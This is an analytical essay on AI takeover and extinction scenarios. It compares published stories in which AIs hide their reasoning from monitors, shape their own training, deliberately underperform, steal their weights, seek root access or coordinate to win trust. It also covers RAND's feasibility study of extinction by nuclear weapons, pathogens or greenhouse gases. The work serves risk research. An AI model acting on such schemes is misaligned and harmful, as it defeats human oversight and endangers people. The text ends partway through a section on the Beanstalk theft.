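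Shlegeris divides the alignment problem into Christiano's low-stakes setting and a high-stakes one, in which developers have an expensive but reliable way to tell whether a proposed action would be catastrophic. Some people ask why, if an AI could take over the world in a single action, developers would not have it perform a few enormously useful actions and check each one. Shlegeris replies that he is not assuming an AI that powerful. He thinks people's control may be so precarious that they could lose much of it through a few small changes, even when the AI cannot yet do anything spectacular.

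One commenter found the archetype too narrow, because an AI could also break into an unrelated server, get a stranger to buy computing power for it, talk a researcher into giving it more of the existing datacentre or threaten someone influential. Shlegeris accepted these examples and said that in each one the AI takes somebody else's resource in a way that stops people from observing it or interfering. He later wished he had written "either escaping from the datacenter or getting root access to it".

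An AI with root access can use its owners' chips, electricity and research, but it loses everything if they shut it down. An escaped copy survives a shutdown, but it has to find and pay for its own computers, and nobody is working to improve it.

The same commenter also argued that preventing these thefts would only postpone the hardest problem. He expected most worlds that survived the first danger to succumb to a later, more capable AI, which might kill nearly everyone with a weapon or an invention. Shlegeris answered that if people still controlled such an AI, they would need to check only a few of its actions before it had done something powerful enough to make the world safe. This assumes they can check actions far beyond anything they have seen before. That assumption is fair here, because he was describing the risk that remains once developers have learned to supervise AI systems smarter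 than themselves. Much of the disagreement between the two was about whether developers will learn to do this.

### Years of dependence on people

The AIs in the two most recent stories need people for much longer. One story is from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and SuperSummary's study guide to the book sets out its timetable. A company called Galvanic runs its new model, Sable, on difficult mathematics for 16 hours, using 200,000 GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models). Within an hour, Sable is reasoning in a form that Galvanic's monitoring systems can no longer reliably read. Sable has no direct internet access, but it predicts that Galvanic will train it further on whatever thinking led to good answers, so it includes in its solutions the thoughts it wants later copies to have. It also avoids proving the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous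 unsolved problem, because that would attract attention.

Galvanic could stop the run at any moment during those 16 hours. Instead the run ends as planned, and Galvanic's own engineers train Sable's plan into the next version, so the owner turns the AI's temporary access into something lasting.

Days later, corporate customers are running Sable on their networks. Copies there steal Sable's *weights*, the eight-terabyte file of learned numbers that makes up the model. They set up an unmonitored copy on 2,000 GPUs, obtained through some mixture of theft, fraud, blackmail and diverted computing capacity. That is 1% of the chips Sable had on the first night, but Galvanic cannot switch them off. Sable spends the next two months gathering money, helpers and robots. Three months after that, its main concern becomes rival AI projects. It sabotages many of them, though some military laboratories remain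 out of reach.

Sable still needs people to keep its infrastructure running, so it wants to weaken human control without losing that infrastructure. It causes a pandemic that lets it choose whom to save. Soon every GPU in the world is running a smaller version of Sable to design treatments, and within six months a tenth of the world's population has died. Robots gradually replace these workers. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable understands its own workings well enough to make itself superintelligent, and about a week later it has the beginnings of the molecular machinery that Yudkowsky described in 2022.

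Yudkowsky and Soares do not think an AI would need all this time. In "Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?", on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they explain that they wanted an especially slow and comprehensible scenario from among the plausible ones. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have jumped from the first night to superintelligence. In that version the company would have supplied everything, so Sable would not have needed stolen chips or robots in a barn. They included the months of accumulation partly because readers would have found a faster story less plausible.

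According to *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a sufficiently paranoid company could have prevented the disaster by seeing the warning signs and shutting Sable down immediately. It would also have had to give up at some point instead of trying cleverer plans until the warning signs disappeared.

The AI steals much less in *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues. In September 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of its model Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. Agent-4 has its own goals and significant control over the company's daily operations, including cybersecurity. It stays and tries to look trustworthy instead of trying to escape, because that way it will get to design its successor.

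Researchers then find evidence that Agent-4 is working against them, but it is circumstantial, and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. In October, a joint committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Officials had already agreed to an emergency shutdown system for datacentres where anyone detects something suspicious. They could probably have cut off Agent-4 quickly, but they never decided to.

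Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to serve its own interests, and OpenBrain puts it to work in November. By December, Agent-5 is advising members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders. It could attempt a coup, but people could probably still "pull the plug", so it prefers to gain influence through existing institutions. *AI 2027* describes December as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future. In 2028, the United States and China create special zones where AI directs the building of factories, and by the end of that year the factories produce a million robots a month. In mid-2030, a successor system kills most people with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors.

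About two and a half years pass between the point of no return and the killing. The AI has the trust of powerful people at the start of that period and an industrial economy by the end. It has no reason to hurry, because people have stopped trying to take anything back and waiting makes success more certain. The summary on the *AI 2027* website says the AI has little difficulty getting people to deploy it more widely, because they wanted to do so anyway. Kokotajlo and his colleagues think the plot would work even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist.

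*AI 2027* also has a second ending, which shares everything up to the committee's decision. There, according to AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down. The 2026 piece then describes a scenario with a closer race, in which two American competitors are only a month behind OpenBrain, compared with three to nine months for the other companies in *AI 2027*. With a smaller lead, OpenBrain would risk more by pausing, so people might be less willing to withdraw access even when they knew they should.

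### The five stories compared

Some of the stories include an explicit point of no return. For the others, the table gives the earliest moment after which switching the AI off would probably not have helped.

| Story | What the AI holds before it acts openly | Who could withdraw it | How long this lasts | Point of no return | What the AI holds in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, as *Superintelligence 8* summarises him | Its developers' computers, and others if it escapes | The developers, until it escapes | Not stated | Its escape, or the start of open action | Control of the world |
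| MIRI (Yudkowsky's example) | An internet connection, some money and one helper | The developers, a supplier or the helper | Not stated | When the machinery begins to copy itself | Machines that need no human infrastructure |
| Shlegeris | Hidden control of its datacentre | The owners, if they notice | About a month | When it can defend the datacentre | Defended datacentres and factories |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, as SuperSummary summarises them | 200,000 GPUs for a night, then customers' networks and 2,000 hidden GPUs | Galvanic at first, then whoever finds the hidden copy | 16 hours, then days, then at least five months | Theft of the weights, if nobody finds the hidden copy | The world's infrastructure, then the planet itself |
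| *AI 2027* | Authority that a company and a government have given it | The company and the government | About three months after the first warning | About the end of December 2027 | A worldwide robot economy |

In three of these stories, the point of no return comes before the AI controls anything it could defend by force. Yudkowsky's self-copying machinery and Sable's hidden chips are safe because nobody knows about them. Agent-5 is safe because the people who could shut it down are happy with what it does for them. Shlegeris's AI is the clearest exception, because its owners can recover everything until the AI can protect the building.

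In every story, the AI eventually gains lasting possession of resources, which it uses to follow up on its first attack. Robots run the economy in place of dead workers, and drones search for survivors. Yudkowsky's 2022 example is the only one in which the first attack leaves no survivors. Even there, the AI ends up with machinery that outlasts its access, so the story is not one of purely borrowed access. These stories don't show that every AI catastrophe eventually requires possession, because the writers set out to describe takeovers. None of them describes an AI that kills hundreds of millions of people and then loses its access.

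The agreement between the stories is also weaker evidence than five independent opinions would be. Yudkowsky wrote one of them and co-wrote another, and Kasirzadeh traces the discussion that Bostrom systematised back to Yudkowsky's earlier informal writing. Writing a story can expose gaps in an argument and show that a sequence of events is coherent, but it cannot show how often that sequence would succeed, because the writer also decides what the defenders do.

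*AI 2027* tested its plot more than most, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It gives 2027 as the single most likely year for AGI at the time of publication, with later median dates, and says that progress during that year could plausibly be five times slower or faster. At a fifth of the pace, the three months between the first warning and the loss of control would become 15 months, which might be enough for the committee to meet again and change its mind. From October 2027 onwards, the story guesses at the strategy of systems more capable than the forecasters, which it compares to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

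AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its video retelling describes how the video replaced several of Sable's more speculative features with ones closer to today's models. In the video, for instance, Sable reasons in text and runs as many separate copies instead of one mind spread over 200,000 chips. The document concludes that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough to create the danger. The retelling shows that the plot does not depend on the replaced features, but it keeps the passive company and the successful theft, so it is only a limited check on the book.

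### Losing control without a takeover

Two slower accounts don't involve an AI with a plan. In one, Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, ordinary harms from AI such as misinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and lost jobs build up and make one another worse. She compares the process to a frog in slowly heating water. Her paper argues against the view, quoted from Toby Ord, that an existential catastrophe must by its nature be a decisive moment in history.

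Each AI system in this account has an operator who could turn it off at any time, but no one operates all of them or is responsible for their combined effect. The point of no return comes when society can no longer absorb a shock, and people might not recognise it until the shock arrives. Turning off the systems after that would not restore trust or rebuild institutions. Kasirzadeh suggests that regular monitoring and expert judgement could help to locate this point, but she leaves the estimate to others. Without one, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the hypothesis.

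*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a different slow loss. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work and thought to function. Workers in the United States receive about 60% of national income, a share that has stayed stable for more than a century, and their spending guides what companies produce. If AI did nearly all the work, money would no longer flow mainly to workers. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits would also have little incentive to ensure that its citizens were represented.

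No AI has to seek power for this to happen. Companies that kept people in charge would lose business to companies that did not, and people who expected automation would be less willing to invest in human skills. Trouble in one system would also spread to the others. Voters might want the state to protect their jobs, but the companies replacing them would have more money to influence politicians and public opinion. *Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes a relative form, in which people stay rich but have less and less say over where the economy goes, from an absolute form, in which they can no longer afford basic needs.

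In the relative form, people might keep legal ownership of nearly everything while AI systems controlled it. They could live on dividends from companies whose decisions they no longer understood or influenced. Shareholders, voters and customers could in principle take authority back, but anyone who did so alone would lose money or influence to those who did not. Kulveit and colleagues give no date or duration for the point of no return. They describe a loss that becomes "effectively irreversible" once people no longer have enough economic, political or cultural power to reverse it.

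Kulveit and colleagues support their claim with arguments about incentives and have no case of such a loss of human influence to study. Past oppressive societies still depended on people, which left those people some influence and limited how badly rulers could treat them. The argument therefore depends on whether AI will replace human labour across nearly all cognitive work. If some essential jobs still needed people, those people could strike. The argument also depends on whether citizens could still use their votes and property rights after losing their bargaining power as workers. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they could, and add that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to solve the problem.

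As in gradual disempowerment, people in *AI 2027* willingly hand over authority, each time for a good reason. But Agent-4 and its successors share a hidden aim and coordinate to achieve it, so someone who discovered that aim in time could have stopped them by shutting down one system. Gradual disempowerment has no single system whose shutdown would stop it.

### What researchers find plausible

Many surveys of expert opinion do not ask how a catastrophe would happen. The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven later regretted taking part in a survey by the organisation AI Impacts. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that it emphasised human extinction "without specifying by which mechanism". Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is still important to know whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern. Her reply is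 reasonable, but knowing this doesn't tell us whether an AI would need to hold resources for long to cause a catastrophe.

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, did ask about mechanisms. In August 2020 they contacted 135 researchers at leading AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" option:

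- A single hostile AI quickly becomes capable of complete world domination.
- Several AIs, which developers have accidentally trained to seek influence, fail catastrophically together.
- AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure in place of what people actually care about, and people permanently lose some influence over the future.
- AI makes a war between people worse, and the war causes the catastrophe.
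- People deliberately misuse AI.

The median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other", but respondents disagreed strongly. Of the respondents, 77% gave at least one scenario a probability of 5% or less, and every scenario was given 70% or more by at least one respondent. Respondents' median confidence was low, at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. More than two thirds (69%) had become less convinced of the single-AI scenario since they started working in the field.

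The survey's scenarios sort catastrophes by cause, so the answers are little help in judging how long an AI would have to hold anything. A single AI that dominated the world might have prepared for years or struck within a day. The scenario about goals that are easy to measure leads to something like gradual disempowerment. War and misuse could cause a catastrophe without any AI possessing resources, and respondents gave those two scenarios roughly as much weight as the others. This is some evidence that researchers don't think an AI must possess resources for a catastrophe to happen, although people who misused AI or fought a war might still need resources of their own.

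Caution is also warranted because the scenarios can overlap, and the definition of catastrophe included cases where humanity fell far short of its potential by using too little AI. Clarke and colleagues advise readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". Their respondents also answered before four of the five takeover stories had appeared. Most of the "other" scenarios that some respondents described in comments had no public write-up.

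Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used AI language models to look for the reasons behind such differences in what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI risk between 2018 and 2026. They had the models break each argument into premises and label these as facts, forecasts, definitions, causal claims or values. On existential risk they found 209 conclusions, of which 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. They then compared 9,182 pairs of opposing arguments, judged that 7,526 of them truly contradicted each other, and identified the premises on which these pairs disagreed.

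Causal claims made up 40.1% of the root disagreements (those that would remain even if the others were settled), and forecasts made up 25.7%. If disagreements had matched how often speakers used each kind of premise, the shares would have been 28.6% and 10.7%. Facts made up 19.0%, about half of what their frequency would predict, and values made up 11.1%. People who disagree about existential risk seem to differ mostly over how AI will develop and what it will be able to cause.

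One guest, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, expects capabilities to emerge gradually and advances to spread quickly through the industry, so that nobody gains a lasting decisive advantage. He also expects well-behaved AI systems to help people recover from failures. Another guest, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, thinks that an existential failure gives no second chance. In terms of the previous section's model, they disagree about whether people can respond before an AI completes a harmful action, and about how much of the harm people could repair.

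The study covers one podcast's guests and only the reasons they gave in public. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196 of them. They checked how faithfully the models had reported the arguments, not how the disagreements were sorted, which also relied on the models' judgement. The finding matches the result of an earlier project that Koçak and colleagues cite, in which opposing experts spent months working through their differences. If both are right, evidence about particular harms could narrow the dispute, because people can rebuild a wrecked computer network much more easily than they can undo an epidemic.

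## Feasibility studies: which harms can be finished fast and which need follow-up

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of what an AI would need in order to kill everyone. They tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They suspected that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for an AI to wipe them out with any tool it might have.

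In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer describes how a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician studied three threats commonly regarded as existential: nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. They examined how an AI might exploit each threat and what obstacles it would face. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. They counted only extinction, so even the collapse of society did not qualify if anyone survived to rebuild. A harm that fell short of this standard could still kill billions of people.

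### Nuclear weapons

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the report at length, lists three ways AI could lead to nuclear war. A government might deliberately give an AI a role in launch decisions. An AI might deceive the people who make those decisions with propaganda about a rival country or false technical data. Or it might gain unauthorised control, most likely through computer networks.

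Propaganda could take years to work, but the AI needs only an audience for it. To mislead officials with false data, the AI needs access to whatever they are looking at until they give the order. It never touches a weapon, so guarding the weapons alone can't stop it. However the order comes about, the launch takes minutes, and nobody can call back a missile in flight.

Vermeer and his colleagues think some people would survive even if an AI fired all of the world's nuclear warheads, more than 12,000 held by nine countries. There are too few warheads to hit everyone directly or to contaminate all the world's farmland. Detonating them over the places with the most to burn would still produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. They found no plausible way for an AI to overcome these constraints and cause extinction.

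According to The Debrief, Edward Geist, another RAND researcher, told a panel that extinction would take "more and bigger bombs", and that a country could probably build such an arsenal if it really wanted to. An AI that had to build the arsenal itself would need to control a large weapons industry for years. But if a state built it for its own reasons, an AI with borrowed access would again need only minutes.

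A small part of today's nuclear arsenal could cause a catastrophe short of extinction, killing ten million people (Sotala's threshold) with no follow-up. Getting access may be extremely difficult because nuclear states guard these systems closely, but that difficulty doesn't determine how long the AI would need to keep access.

### Pathogens

An epidemic spreads without further help from whoever started it. To start one, an AI would have to obtain and prepare a pathogen and arrange its release. RAND's team judged that the AI would need people or generally capable robots for the physical work. Before the release, someone who discovered the plan could stop it by closing an account, refusing an order or warning a helper.

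Societies have survived every earlier plague, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. To leave only 5,000, it would have to kill all but about one person in 1.6 million.

The team concluded that a combination of pathogens could probably be designed to kill nearly everyone it infected, and that an AI could make it spread quickly around the world. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening. If one person in a thousand avoided infection, about eight million people would survive, however deadly the disease was. An AI trying to cause extinction would then have to infect these groups or kill them another way.

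This follow-up could take much longer than the epidemic. An AI that could find and kill 1,000 survivors a day would need more than two years to kill 800,000 people and about 22 years to kill eight million. Under the constant-rate model, an AI that kept its machines for 300 days on average would have about a 7% chance of keeping them for the 800 days needed to kill 800,000 people. The true chance may be higher, because scattered survivors might have no means of taking the machines away. But the machines would also need power and repairs, and RAND's team expects that the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died. The team could not determine whether this scenario is a likely extinction risk, and did not rule it out.

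They also considered combinations of attacks. If an AI followed the release of a pathogen with nuclear strikes on the remaining centres of population, the pathogen would not have to kill as many people. However, the AI would need access to the missiles after the epidemic had shown where people survived, perhaps months later, when the crews and communications needed for a launch might be gone. Firing the missiles at the start would avoid this problem, but the AI would have to guess where the survivors would be.

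Natural disasters might also kill the survivors of an attack. RAND's team notes that a small population without a functioning society would be much more vulnerable to the next catastrophe, so the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people survived to rebuild. In that case the AI would need no follow-up, but it would also have no control over whether or when extinction happened.

### Greenhouse gases

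Vermeer does not think that ordinary climate change could kill everyone, even if an AI accelerated it, because people could move to places that stayed habitable, including the poles. But some industrial gases warm the planet far more strongly than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. He estimates that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, would make the whole planet uninhabitable.

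The amount is small compared with the world's industrial output but very large for a secret operation. Suppose an AI needed as much material as the world's plastics industry makes in nine months. With a hundredth of the industry's capacity, it would need 75 years. With a tenth, it would need seven and a half, and an operation of that size would be very hard to hide. In RAND's analysis, the AI would have to conceal its intentions, its actions and their effects throughout, while evading international monitoring.

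An AI might not need to own the factories. It could place orders through many companies, each of which could stop supplying it, so the plan could depend on borrowed access that the AI kept renewing. Discovery would still end the plan. If the AI had stored the gases, people could seize them and prevent the harm completely. If it had released them as it went, people could prevent further releases but would have to live with the warming from the gases already in the air. An interrupted release, unlike a missile launch, does damage in proportion to the amount released, so even a late response might prevent extinction.

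RAND's team called this scenario a true extinction threat and a "potential falsification of our hypothesis". They added that it was unclear how AI would be instrumental, since people could do the same thing without it. So the only method they were confident could kill everyone also takes the longest to carry out.

| Harm | Access needed before the point of no return | What continues without the AI | Follow-up needed for extinction | Conclusion of RAND's team |
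|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch | Minutes, once the AI can bring about a launch | Fires, fallout and nuclear winter | Killing the survivors | No plausible way to cause extinction |
| Pandemic | As long as it takes to prepare and release the pathogen | The spread of the disease | Reaching isolated communities | Could not determine whether extinction is likely, but did not rule it out |
| Greenhouse gases | Probably years of hidden production | Warming for centuries or longer | Perhaps none, if people cannot reverse the warming | A true extinction threat, but AI's part in it is unclear |

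### RAND's four requirements

From these cases, Vermeer and his colleagues drew up four things an AI would need to cause extinction:

- It must have extinction as its objective.
- It must gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants or the means of launching missiles.
- It must be able to persuade people to help, and to hide what it is doing for long enough to succeed.
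- It must be able to keep operating without people to maintain it.

An AI would have to hide for as long as the harm takes to complete, which could be a few minutes for a launch if it already has access, but years for producing gases. It would have to operate without people for as long as the follow-up takes, so if it had to search for survivors for 22 years, it would have to keep itself running that long.

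The other two requirements also become harder to meet as plans get longer. An AI needs to control a launch system only for a moment, but a chemical industry for years. It also has to keep its objective until the plan is finished. If developers retrained or replaced it every few months, they might change its goals and so end a ten-year plan they never knew existed.

Vermeer writes that an AI lacking any one of the four requirements would fail, but his own gas scenario suggests an exception. According to The Sociable, the report's minimum list for that scenario is large-scale manufacturing, concealment and the objective of extinction. It does not include surviving without people. If the gases stayed in the air for centuries and people could not remove them, it would make no difference whether the AI was still running.

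The requirement that an AI aim at extinction also holds only for the kinds of attack the team studied. They concluded that nobody would cause extinction by accident with nuclear weapons, pathogens or gases. But in Greenblatt's account, AIs that already rule the world might cause it as a side effect of industrial growth.

Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development because people would lose its benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. He recommends reducing nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and investing in AI safety research. The first three would limit the damage even if nobody cut off the AI's access in time. This makes them especially useful against nuclear launches and epidemics, where the response is most likely to come too late.

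### Winning control without killing everyone

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works on risks of human extinction, published a reply the following month. It objected that RAND's team had tried to predict the plans of something much cleverer than themselves, and had given no reason why an advanced AI would choose only from their three methods. The objection is fair, but people can examine only the methods they can describe, and it would be stronger if the Observatory had added a fourth method and shown that it could work. Yudkowsky's self-copying machinery is a candidate, although nobody has shown that an AI could build it.

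The Observatory's main argument is that conquerors win by showing enough strength to convince people that resistance is pointless, and seldom by killing everyone. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the nine million inhabitants of the Netherlands, after which the country surrendered. The Observatory concludes that an AI could win control with comparatively little killing. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. The AI might also weaken resistance by spreading false beliefs, or steal money and hire people to do what it could not do itself.

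The history of the bombing supports only part of this argument. German troops had invaded the Netherlands four days earlier, and soldiers on both sides had already died, so the conquest took more than the 1,150 deaths from the bombing. Germany also threatened to bomb other cities. Dutch commanders surrendered to an army that was already in their country and could continue killing if they refused. Germany then held the country for five years with troops, police and a civil administration that relied on Dutch officials.

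An AI that had borrowed access to a few weapons could make a similar threat, but people could take the weapons away. A threat works only while the people threatened believe it can still be carried out, so an AI that wanted people to obey for ten years would need a threat that they could not remove in that time. Rotterdam suggests that a conqueror with a great deal of force may need to kill only a few people, but it does not suggest that an AI with little force could win control that way.

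An AI might get the equivalent of an army in other ways. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 needs no soldiers of its own because officials trust it and follow its advice. Governments or companies might side with an AI because it helped them against their rivals. Any of these supporters could withdraw their help, so the AI's power would be borrowed at first. It might still last for years if each supporter feared losing out to the others.

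In another respect, an AI might be more secure than the German occupiers of the Netherlands. Allied armies came from outside and ended that occupation. If an AI controlled every country, there would be no outside army to end its control, though it might still never choose to cause human extinction.

RAND's team and the Observatory were answering different questions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, divides the usual extinction scenarios into those that involve weapons of mass destruction and those in which AI systems escape human control. RAND's three cases test whether an AI could kill everyone with particular weapons. They don't address whether it could first take control and then kill people slowly. An AI in control would no longer have to hide, and it could make people maintain its machines until it had replaced those people.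 It would still need lasting possession of resources before it started killing.

The Observatory admits that its scenario is speculative and that calculations could do little to prove or disprove it. Its likelihood is therefore hard to judge. The Observatory calls RAND's conclusion "vastly overconfident", but does not explain how an AI would acquire the force that Germany had in 1940. It agrees with RAND's team that an AI's abilities matter more to this question than its intentions, and it finds several of the study's results alarming. RAND's report treats two of the three routes to nuclear war, deception and unauthorised control, as serious risks whether or not anyone would survive the war.

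### Running without people

A post from AI Impacts, responding to Yudkowsky's image of everyone falling dead within the same second, argues that an AI that killed everyone would also destroy itself. Its computers need people to run the power stations and make spare parts. GPUs last about five to seven years, and making new ones depends on a global supply chain with only a few important companies at each step. Much of the necessary knowledge is in engineers' heads, and other organisations have found it difficult to copy.

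The physical scale is also daunting. The American electricity grid alone has 70,000 substations and 180 million power poles, according to a 2024 report cited in Switchgear Magazine's *Should We Turn the Electricity Grid Over To AI?*. It also has 5.5 million miles of distribution lines.

An AI would not need all of this. It could keep one site running, perhaps a datacentre with its own solar panels, and carefully shut down most other machines. If it needed only one in twenty of the world's GPUs at a time, each GPU lasted six years in use, and the spares did not deteriorate in storage, the stock would last 120 years. Real spares would deteriorate, and other equipment would fail too, but the AI might still have much longer than six years to learn how to make new chips. It would still need people or robots to fetch and install the spares and clean the solar panels. A commenter on the AI Impacts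 post complained that it overlooked partial solutions like this because it did not try to solve the problem as an AI would.

The post argues that an AI could not be confident of working out how to do everything without practice, so killing everyone first would be a gamble on untested skills. An AI could practise beforehand, but people would notice it making semiconductors or maintaining a power grid far more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. It could also force or persuade skilled workers to help until it had learned their jobs, but it would need the cooperation of many people all over the world.

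This reasoning applies only to an AI with long-term goals. AI Impacts points out that an AI without them would have less reason to seize resources or kill everyone, but also notes that some people commit murder-suicide. An AI that overestimated its skills might also attack too early and destroy both sides.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR (an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems), defined this independence in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. A population of AIs is *self-sufficient* if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human dropped dead. The AIs would have to maintain power stations and buildings, mine the quartz for new chips and adapt to changes in the environment, including pollution from their own industry. Cotra thinks AIs might become self-sufficient within five years and are more likely than not to do so within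 ten.

She defended the forecast against the journalist Timothy B. Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*. Lee put the chance of AI self-sufficiency within 20 years at less than 10%, with a median of 50 years and a 10 or 20% chance that it would never happen. He has seen physical technology spread slowly. For example, one company's delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere, but six years later they still weren't, though the company had grown a great deal. Lee expects humanoid robots to face the same problems on a larger scale, since they still lack the dexterity of a human hand and need frequent repairs. Even after someone builds a robot that can do everything a person can, he thinks producing 100 million or a billion of them cheaply would take another 10 to 20 years.

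Cotra thinks the robots' main weakness is their software, which is improving quickly. She estimates that factories already make around 10,000 humanoid robots a year, and asks whether people should extrapolate if production doubles every year. At that rate, manufacturers would have made about 10 million robots in total after ten years, and would pass 100 million in the fourteenth year and a billion in the seventeenth. Cotra says an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, so ten years of doubling would be enough if the robots were good enough and lasted. Ten years would not be enough if Lee is right about the number, or if the robots wore out within weeks.

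Lee and Cotra also disagree about how quickly AIs could acquire knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI systems on this knowledge, and that more capable AIs would learn quickly by trial and error. She also thinks AIs might skip humanoid robots and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some way, but thinks it might take decades.

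Daniel Kokotajlo's view is closer to Cotra's. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he said that once AGI existed in datacentres, the main obstacle would be physical bodies and infrastructure, and he expected a rapid transformation of the economy to overcome it.

Cotra and Lee disagree less about AIs that still use some human labour. Cotra asked Lee to imagine people who do unskilled work while wearing cameras and earpieces, through which an AI tells them exactly what to do. Lee thought that AIs could run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything, if the people were willing. Cotra suggested that thousands of people might be enough alongside millions of robots. Lee thought it would take closer to tens of millions, because a mine in Chile needs somebody in Chile to do the last 1% of the work.

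Cotra accepts that AIs could take over the world and keep firm control while still depending on people for some physical work. The AIs would have to keep these workers obedient, because if enough of them stopped work together, they could shut the AIs down. A few thousand workers in one place might be easy to watch. Tens of millions scattered around the world would be harder to control, but would also find it harder to organise a strike.

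AI Impacts seems too confident that people would notice an AI preparing to do without them. Cotra expects chip makers and AI companies to automate their own work as fast as they can, because it will be profitable. An AI could then practise running the supply chain at its owners' request and in full view of them. The owners could still switch the machines off, so the AI would have only borrowed access. Cotra suggests watching for signs that an AI is trying to become more self-sufficient, but these would be hard to distinguish from its owners' ordinary business plans.

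## Human precedents: military force, coups and a theft made with borrowed votes

People have often used other people's weapons, soldiers and money to do great harm or seize power. These cases show how long they needed access, who could have ended it, and what they had to keep afterwards.

### Holding territory and causing pain

Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, distinguishes two uses of military force. An army can seize and hold territory, which requires being stronger than whoever resists, or it can hurt people and destroy what they value. Opposing strengths cancel out, but two countries can each have the power to devastate the other.

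For most of history, Schelling argues, an army had to defeat the enemy's troops before it could harm the civilians behind them on a large scale. In the First World War, the Germans could not attack French civilians by the million without first breaking through the Allied lines. By August 1945 Japan was defenceless, and Schelling thinks the United States could have killed most of its population without nuclear weapons, through bombing, blockade, invasion and deliberately spread disease. But the campaign would have taken a long time, and he doubts that Americans would have persisted once their wartime anger had faded.

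Nuclear weapons removed both obstacles. Bombers and missiles pass over the opposing army, so a country can now do "monstrous violence" to an undefeated enemy within hours. Schelling was writing about governments that own their arsenals, but his point about speed applies equally to someone who controls an arsenal for an hour and then loses it.

Ruling people by threat takes longer. Schelling argues that the power to hurt works best when held in reserve, because destruction itself gains nothing and people comply only out of fear of more. He compares it to a police grip that makes a suspect walk to jail by hurting him if he resists. The grip stops working when the officer lets go. For the same reason, the German army had to stay in the Netherlands after it bombed Rotterdam.

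A brief threat can have a lasting result if the victim gives up something he cannot get back. Schelling retells a story from Herodotus about Hippias, a tyrant of Athens, whom exiles and Spartans were besieging on the Acropolis. Hippias had plenty of food, and the besiegers would probably have gone home eventually. Then they captured the defenders' children, whose families were trying to send them abroad. To recover the children, Hippias agreed to leave Attica within five days. The besiegers needed the children for only a few days, and Hippias had given up his fortress by the time they were returned. An AI system could similarly use a brief threat to obtain passwords or to get a copy of itself onto a machine that its developers cannot reach.

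Fear of retaliation helps explain why governments with nuclear weapons have not used them against each other, but it may not restrain an AI. Schelling remarks that a driver can bully others off the road by threatening a collision, but that the threat will not work against an unmanned vehicle. An AI that did not care about its own survival, or had copies elsewhere, might be just as hard to deter.

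### The Beanstalk theft

On 17 April 2022, a thief took control of a financial project called Beanstalk for a single computer transaction and emptied it. Beanstalk ran on Ethereum, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, and issued a digital coin, the Bean, meant to be worth one dollar. People who deposited certain coins with Beanstalk received votes in proportion to their deposits, and the software automatically carried out whatever they approved. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on organisations governed this way, Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024) put the organisations' total holdings at more than $30 billion.

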